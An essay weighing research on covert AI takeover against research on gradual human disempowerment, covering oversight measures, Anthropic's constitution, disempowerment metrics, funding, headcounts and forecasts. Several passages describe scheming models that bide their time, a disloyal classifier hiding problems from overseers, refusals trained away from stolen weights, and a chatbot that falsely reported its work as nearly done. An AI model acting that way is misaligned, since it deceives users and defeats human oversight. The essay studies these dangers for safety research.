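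Two-person approval can weaken over time, like any other form of approval, especially as AI writes more of the training code and people read less of it. Developers also have to repeat the checks for every new model. Even a perfect check would help institutions only indirectly, by giving officials an AI adviser they could trust.

### A slower pace of deployment

Deploying AI more slowly would give researchers more time to study each model and institutions more time to adapt. It would help against a scheming AI only if researchers learned something in that time, because a patient AI loses little by waiting. Delaying a model's public release also does not affect its use inside the company that developed it, which can begin months earlier.

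Rules on timing can easily become a formality. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, a US government body called CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but it can't block the release, and the developer can go ahead if the evaluation misses a deadline. Suppose the evaluators can examine 12 models a year and developers submit 30. Then 18 of them (60%) will be released unexamined without anyone breaking the rule. If the evaluators' budget is halved, the figure rises to 80%.

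Lawmakers could reverse the default and require developers to wait until the evaluators finish. An underfunded evaluator would then cause an obvious backlog, giving developers a reason to lobby for a larger budget for the evaluator. They might lobby for easier evaluations instead, so the law would also need to specify what an evaluation includes.

Like human vetoes, a slowdown has to apply to competitors too, and the extra time has to be put to use. If a hospital gets three more years before it automates a department but stops training people as soon as it learns the date, it will end up with no more competence than if it had automated at once.

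### Training models to refuse

People who try to seize power have always needed others to help them, and some refuse. Anthropic tries to preserve this protection in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also tells Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have flawed values without knowing it.

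This is one of the few measures that act on the model and are also aimed at misuse by people. It holds up fairly well against everyday neglect, since a copy of a model doesn't get tired, or intimidated by an insistent manager. But Anthropic has to instil the same disposition in each new model, and it can change the constitution. The constitution also doesn't cover models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses, which could include those that matter most to a government.

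It is less reliable against an opponent. A scheming model could follow the constitution until it had a better opportunity, and someone who stole the model's weights could train away its refusals.

Refusals by copies of one model are also less independent than refusals by people. Suppose a plot needs 50 officials to cooperate, and each has only a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Real officials influence one another, so the real chance would be higher than that. Now suppose 50 copies of one model do the officials' work, and the model refuses 95% of such requests. If the copies all react alike, a single wording has a 5% chance of getting all 50 to cooperate, and the plotter can try another if it fails. The model would therefore have to be far more reliable than any one official to give the same protection.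 Using models from several developers would help, unless the same wording worked on all of them.

Structural disempowerment usually involves no seizure of power that a model could refuse to assist. If a ministry asks Claude to draft letters this year, recommend decisions next year and make those decisions the year after, each request is lawful and reasonable. A model could warn officials that they were losing the ability to do the work themselves, and the constitution discourages kinds of dependence that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. But the officials might well endorse their dependence, because the AI saves them time.

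### Measuring people's loss of influence

These measures would be easier to judge if researchers could tell how much influence people had lost. *Who's in Charge?*, which Duvenaud and Douglas wrote with researchers at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common when users discussed relationships and lifestyle, and the rate rose over time. In some conversations, Claude wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

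Users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI leaves people in control of their lives, and training models on them could make the problem worse.

Newer research on how users feel is consistent with this. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In the spring of 2025, the participants kept diaries, gave interviews and let researchers observe them at home or at work. They most often said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. The researchers sorted these gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. Participants reported the fewest gains in navigating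 institutions.

Even serious errors did not put participants off. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Many participants worried about becoming dependent. Few felt any more powerful in society as a whole, and one said they couldn't stop AI's effects on it.

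Beacock and colleagues caution that people who feel more capable may not have more power or keep their abilities. The sample consisted of daily users, so it would have missed people who gave up on chatbots because they felt worse. Some of the gains were surely real. For example, a parent who learned enough about autism to question a clinician had more influence than before. But a survey of such feelings would fail both parts of the test, because an AI could raise the score by flattering people, and people who gradually lost a skill might still feel capable.

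Indicators that AI systems compile have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the AI's honesty. Nobody could read 1.5 million conversations, so the researchers had Claude classify them. This works well if the classifier is honest, and it could reveal a slow decline that no person would notice. But a disloyal classifier could report that all was well, so the indicator fails against the kind of AI that matters most for covert takeover.

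People could check the classifier by reading a random sample of conversations, but this is expensive when problems are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were a severe case, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two, too few to show whether the AI was hiding half of them. To expect 100 cases, people would have to read 100,000 conversations. At three minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. A national statistics office could afford this, but it would have to solve the privacy problem and protect the budget even in years when the readers found nothing wrong.

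### Ngo's proposal for a field of human empowerment

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks that something like "empowering humans" could become a research field that addresses both takeover and gradual disempowerment. He compares it to ambitious interpretability research, which would be useful whether AI advances suddenly or slowly. He expects such a field to be more productive than one named after gradual disempowerment, and harder to co-opt for other purposes. He says the idea still needs to be developed.

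One starting point already exists. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the agent's action, *S* is the state of the world afterwards, and *I* is the number of bits of information that the state carries about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If an official can approve or reject a grant and the money always follows the decision, the official has one bit of empowerment. If the result follows the decision only 90% of the time, the figure is about 0.53 bits, and if the AI ignores the official, it is zero.

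This would expose a veto that no longer works, but it would miss the typical cases of both dangers. An official who signs every file without reading it still scores one bit, because a rejection would take effect. So does an official who reads carefully but sees only what a scheming AI wants him to see. The formula measures whether a decision has an effect, not whether the person knows enough to make a good one.

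Researchers could measure people's influence more directly by recording whether they succeed at something they want. For example, a benefits office could take 200 real claims that its reviewers had found to be wrongly refused and record how many claimants got the decision reversed within three months. If 160 succeeded one year, and only 80 of another 200 such claimants succeeded five years later, people would have lost influence over the office. They could demand an investigation without first knowing whether a disloyal AI or an overworked appeals team had caused the drop.

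A clever AI could let people win small appeals while it kept control of the budget, so researchers would also need to follow larger attempts, such as campaigns to change a policy or replace the office's AI supplier. These attempts are too rare and too varied to give a reliable success rate. Ngo's proposal could produce useful measures for ordinary dealings with institutions fairly soon, but for control over the most important decisions it still mostly provides a shared term.

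## How researchers choose where to work

Measures that work against both covert takeover and structural disempowerment cover only part of each danger, so researchers and donors still have to divide their time and money. The usual way to compare the two is to multiply the probability of a danger by the share of it that some extra effort would remove. If *T* is the probability of a takeover and a year of someone's work removes a share *t* of it, the work is worth *T* × *t*. If *S* is the probability of a structural outcome and the same year would remove a share *s* of that, structural work is worth *S* × *s*. It is therefore the better choice when

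*s* / *t* > *T* / *S*.

The left side is the tractability of structural work relative to takeover work. If the structural outcome is four times as likely, for example, structural work is the better choice as long as it is more than a quarter as tractable as takeover work. This assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad.

### The estimates

In a reply to Fabien Roger, one commentator gave a probability of about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy. The commentator put scheming at 20%, and a resulting takeover at perhaps 10% after mitigations such as AI control. On these estimates, structural work would do as much good as work on takeover even if it were only a quarter as tractable. A team that removed 1% of the takeover risk in a year would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, and a team working on the structural risk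 would achieve the same reduction by removing 0.25% of it.

However, the 10% risk depends on somebody doing the work on AI control. A researcher deciding whether to do that work should start from the risk without it, which could be as high as 20%. At 20%, the threshold would be a half.

The structural figure is high because the commentator thinks people often fail to act on dangers they understand. Governments know a great deal about climate change and still do too little, and AI developers keep going despite the risks they describe. One person replied that the latest climate reports are much less alarming about the current course than this suggests, and asked how the world became so prosperous if coordination is that hard.

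Davidson guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe, which is a reason to work on takeover instead. To justify choosing structural work only to prevent total disempowerment, a researcher would have to think it over ten times as tractable as takeover work.

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 40. Much of the gap arises because the commentator counts power concentration as a structural outcome and Davidson doesn't. Davidson gives power concentration and misalignment each 10 times the weight of total disempowerment. Adding power concentration to the structural side changes his ratio of misalignment to structural outcomes from 10/1 to 10/11.

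| Estimate | Structural outcome | Takeover or misalignment | Tractability that structural work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator, with AI control in place | 40% | 10% | 0.25 times |
| Commentator, without it | 40% | Up to 20% | Up to 0.5 times |
| Davidson, total disempowerment only | 1 part | 10 parts | 10 times |
| Davidson, including power concentration | 11 parts | 10 parts | 0.9 times |

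The last row somewhat overstates the case for structural work, because Davidson's category of power concentration includes coups. A measure that stops a general from seizing power with AI may do nothing to help a ministry whose officials have stopped reading files. His category of misalignment catastrophe is also broader than covert takeover.

Other published numbers are harder to use. In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a 70–80% probability of "doom" by 2100, by which he means the destruction of almost everything he values. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud's figure covers both. He thinks it most likely that people get partway into gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or that a much faster takeover comes first. His figure also depends on his values, and he would lower it to 5–10% if he thought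 it was good in itself for unfamiliar beings to compete and flourish. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of more than 50% to stable autocracy as the default result of the current course, but its author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

None of these people has a track record of predicting such events, because none has happened. The estimates are most useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who accepts all of the commentator's probabilities but thinks the structural outcomes would be half as bad as a takeover should raise the threshold from a quarter to a half.

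### What the formula leaves out

Gradual disempowerment can run its full course only if no AI takeover happens first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls it a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats. This reduces the value of preventing a takeover, because in some of the worlds where researchers succeed, people will lose power anyway.

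Let *D* be the probability of a structural outcome in a world without a takeover. The chance of avoiding both dangers is

(1 − *T*) × (1 − *D*).

If the commentator's 10% and 40% are shares of all possible futures, *D* is 0.40/0.90, or 44%, and the chance of avoiding both dangers is 50%. Eliminating takeover would raise that chance by only 5.6 points, to 55.6%, while eliminating the structural danger would raise it by 40 points. Structural work would therefore need to be only about a seventh as tractable as takeover work to be equally worthwhile, rather than a quarter. The correction multiplies the threshold by 1 − *D*, so it matters most to people who think drift is likely.

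The dangers also affect each other. If Douglas is right that structural pressure makes a takeover more likely, work on that pressure may reduce both dangers. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and the chance of total disempowerment is a tenth of that, in line with Davidson's ratio. A project that removes 1% of the structural danger lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points. If it also removes 0.1% of the takeover danger, for example by giving hospitals a reason to keep reviewing what their AI does, it lowers the total by another 0.01 points. To match takeover work, the project would then need to be only five times as tractable, instead of ten. Takeover work has a similar added benefit, since Davidson expects loyal AI to help people repair their institutions later.

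A person's skills may matter more than either correction. Duvenaud suggested that choosing which of the two dangers to work on might not be so important, partly because they call for somewhat different skills. A constitutional lawyer might need three years to become a mediocre interpretability researcher but could start working on rules for AI in government next week. For that lawyer, *s*/*t* could be 20 even if it is well below 1 for the average person in AI safety. The reverse holds for an engineer who already knows how to build scheming evaluations.

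Duvenaud's other reason was that aligned AI may eventually work on the problem of gradual disempowerment on behalf of the people it serves, though he isn't certain that it could solve their collective action problems.

### How many people work on each danger

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 the total was about 400. The analysis lists staff by organisation and gives each organisation one category, so it allows a rough comparison:

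| Kind of work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Three organisations that study structural change or power concentration | 15 |

The three organisations are the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which has five people and led the gradual disempowerment paper; Forethought, which has eight; and Formation Research, which has two. The count is crude because some evaluators test for dangers other than scheming, and some of the 500 non-technical staff work on laws that would limit delegation. Readers pointed out that the analysis leaves out many university researchers and Chinese institutes, and a member of one centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But such errors would have to be very large to close a gap of 233 to 15.

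A later post, *Extreme power concentration* (2026), gives a similar figure for a narrower subject. It says perhaps a dozen people work on power concentration full-time. Its author, who works in the field at EuroSafeAI, adds that most people seem to agree the problem is large, but many aren't sure what to do about it.

A small field can be a good place to work because nobody has yet done the easiest work. If each doubling of a field removes the same share of its danger, and a doubling is worth as much in a field of 15 people as in a field of 233, one more person in the smaller field would achieve as much as nearly 16 more in the larger. Structural work would meet even Davidson's tenfold requirement if a doubling there removed about two-thirds as large a share of the danger as a doubling of takeover work.

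That assumption favours the small field. Fifteen more interpretability researchers can train probes on the next model, but fifteen more people studying how to align a civilisation may spend their first year debating what that goal means. That debate could be useful, but it might not reduce the danger.

### Money and fellowships

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses, based on public information, for the main donors. The four that expect to give most in 2026 are these:

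| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The total is $1.7 billion, about three and a half times the 2025 figure. The bulletin doesn't divide the money by danger, and many grants would be hard to classify. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants off-switches and committees that can veto AI projects, which could help against both dangers.

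Grant totals also leave out much of the support for work on preventing takeover. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) could itemise only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, yet it counted 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025. AI companies employ many of the researchers directly, and investors have put about $268 million into safety startups of various kinds. Tools for inspecting a model are much easier to sell than a redesigned appeals system that keeps a ministry answerable to claimants, so structural work probably depends more on donors and universities.

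Donors have begun to offer money for this work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and separate funding for people who want to move into the field. Its 12 priority areas include secret loyalties, oversight of AI in government, and the political economy of a country whose revenue no longer comes from its citizens' work. Even 50 grants at the top of that range would cost $100 million a year, less than a third of what Longview expects to direct to grantees in 2026. A shortage of people with good proposals may therefore limit the field more than a shortage of money. Longview calls the understanding of the threat and its solutions "nascent".

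Fellowships and hiring show the same imbalance. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's fellowship for safety research since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. FAR.AI, a technical safety organisation, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. This expansion would add as many people as the three structural organisations employed in 2025.

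Much of the purpose of fellowships on structural disempowerment is to work out what the research should be. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, has a stream led by Drago and Laine. Its fellows study questions such as where teams of people and AI can stay competitive with AI alone, according to MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*. In another stream, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, wants projects that turn broad theses about institutions into workable research agendas. The Center for AI Safety ran a three-month fellowship in the summer of 2026 for scholars in economics, law and international relations, who chose their own research directions. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited people to apply even if they had "no concrete idea for what to do".

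### Whether structural work is ready for more people

Duvenaud used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, so he knows both kinds of work. He thinks takeover research still needs more money, but he told Wiblin that research on aligning civilisation is even more underfunded in relative terms and far harder to make progress on.

He wants better forecasting, governance and coordination, but he limits his claim of neglect, since hardly anyone opposes better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions that use language models, with the assumption that people could lose nearly everything if the design is bad. Over two years he asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, how a good future after human-level AI would work. The nearest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher, which barely covered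 power, the state or what people would do.

Researchers can start on some projects now. Duvenaud is training a language model only on text written before about 1930, with several others including Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models. They can ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, compare its answers with what happened, and improve their method until it works. They would then use the same method with a current model to forecast the 2030s. Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus and co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, is helping to develop an index of disempowerment. Other researchers use language models to simulate small villages or economies and see which arrangements are stable. Duvenaud admits that these simulations are ridiculously oversimplified.

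All of these projects would help people understand the structural danger, but none would reduce it directly, so *s* in the formula depends on what somebody later does with the results. By contrast, a new monitoring method for AI agents can reduce the danger of covert takeover as soon as a developer installs it.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle large problems, is similarly cautious about gradual disempowerment. It labels its profile of the problem "exploratory", is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are, and considers it unclear which interventions are best. It recommends research first, especially by people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science as well as machine learning. If researchers find good solutions, people in government and policy could later put them into practice.

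It also lists four reasons why someone might give the problem low priority, which affect different parts of the calculation. Advanced AI might solve the problem by default, which would lower *S*. Good solutions might not exist, which would put *s* near zero. The other two reasons concern how bad the outcome would be. People might lose some influence without an existential catastrophe, or a future without human control might turn out nearly as good as the alternatives. More research could settle fairly soon whether good solutions exist, at least for particular remedies. More evidence may not help with the last objection, because it is a question of values.

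### If AI surpasses experts before 2028

Forecasts of AI progress can change the choice of where to work even if the probabilities stay the same, because a project helps only if it finishes in time. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier, but by 10 November they had changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI will probably be able in 2027 to replace a company's human AI researchers, even if those were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

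Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were between 1.3 and 3 times, so the evidence is less precise than the change of mind might suggest. But several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

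Suppose developers can put a new test for hidden aims into use within a year, but a reform of public agencies takes five, and that the reform is worthless if AI surpasses experts before 2028. If the chance of that is *f*, the commentator's threshold becomes

0.25 / (1 − *f*).

With *f* at 35%, structural work is the better choice if it is more than 0.38 times as tractable as takeover work. With *f* at 65%, as in the shorter forecast, that threshold nearly doubles to 0.71. Structural work is still the better choice if it is about as tractable as takeover work.

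This may undervalue institutional reform, since ministries would still exist in 2032 and people would still want to control them. It may also overvalue reform, because a rapid advance would probably increase the risk of AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would put people in an extremely bad position. They conclude that developers urgently need to pause or slow down, ideally across the industry and then under an international agreement.

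Fast progress is also a reason to hurry with some structural work. Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before it becomes obvious that listening to people no longer brings any benefit. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration could plausibly occur within five years, and asks for useful results in months instead of years. Short forecasts are therefore a clearer reason to choose quick projects over slow ones than to choose takeover work over structural work. A contract clause on AI that a union can negotiate this spring may be worth more than an interpretability method that needs six years of basic research.

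A short timeline also favours skills that people already have. Lifland and colleagues think AI may surpass the best machine learning researchers before an economist who started a two-year machine learning course in January 2027 could finish it. Someone who expects that to happen around 2050 would have time to retrain.

### The dispute over the term "gradual disempowerment"

Richard Ngo accepts that people could lose power gradually but worries about the effect of the name "gradual disempowerment". He predicts that people who are uncomfortable with the idea of an AI takeover will use the term to stay in the AI safety movement without having to discuss takeover. He thinks Christiano's writings corrected real mistakes but had a similar effect, giving people at AI companies intellectual cover for safety work that wasn't even meant to apply to much more powerful systems. He recalls that the news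 site Vox presented Christiano's scenario as creepier than the Terminator films, and thinks both Christiano and Vox played down elements such as robot armies.

Ngo therefore planned to avoid the term and to describe his own research with phrases such as "understanding power".

Kulveit replied that this mostly didn't match his experience. One term can't replace the other, because "understanding power" names an area of study and "gradual disempowerment" names a process. He and his co-authors already use a neutral label for the area, "post-AGI (artificial general intelligence) civilizational equilibria", although "gradual disempowerment" would have been easier to promote. *Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria* announced the third meeting under that name, in Berkeley in May 2026.

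Kulveit also doubted that the idea gives anyone at an AI company a convenient excuse for ordinary technical work. He sees an odd coalition of people who would prefer not to think about structural disempowerment. Some believe everyone may soon die in a takeover and regard anything else as a distraction. Others want the company they trust to win the race, and still others would like AI safety to be a technical problem with no politics. He had already complained in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025) that people avoid the subject in consistent ways, including by leaving it to future AI.

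Ngo and Kulveit each suspect that people use one danger to avoid thinking about the other. Ngo conceded that most people now working on gradual disempowerment are sincere and already take takeover seriously, and that avoiding the term altogether would go too far. He would still use it for the specific threat, but not as the name of a community. For now, the headcounts support Kulveit. If all 15 people at the three structural organisations had worked on interpretability, evaluations and control instead, those fields would have grown by about 6%.

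But Ngo's prediction is about what happens once the term becomes popular, and the new money could make it popular quickly. Another participant feared that people concerned mainly with the present harms of AI would take over the subject, or that it would become the cause of one political party. Longview's call for proposals guards against some of this. Longview wants proposals that focus tightly on AI-enabled power concentration, not on existing inequalities, and it excludes partisan projects. It also asks applicants to consider whether their work could worsen the risk from power-seeking AI, which few people could do well without having thought about AI takeover.
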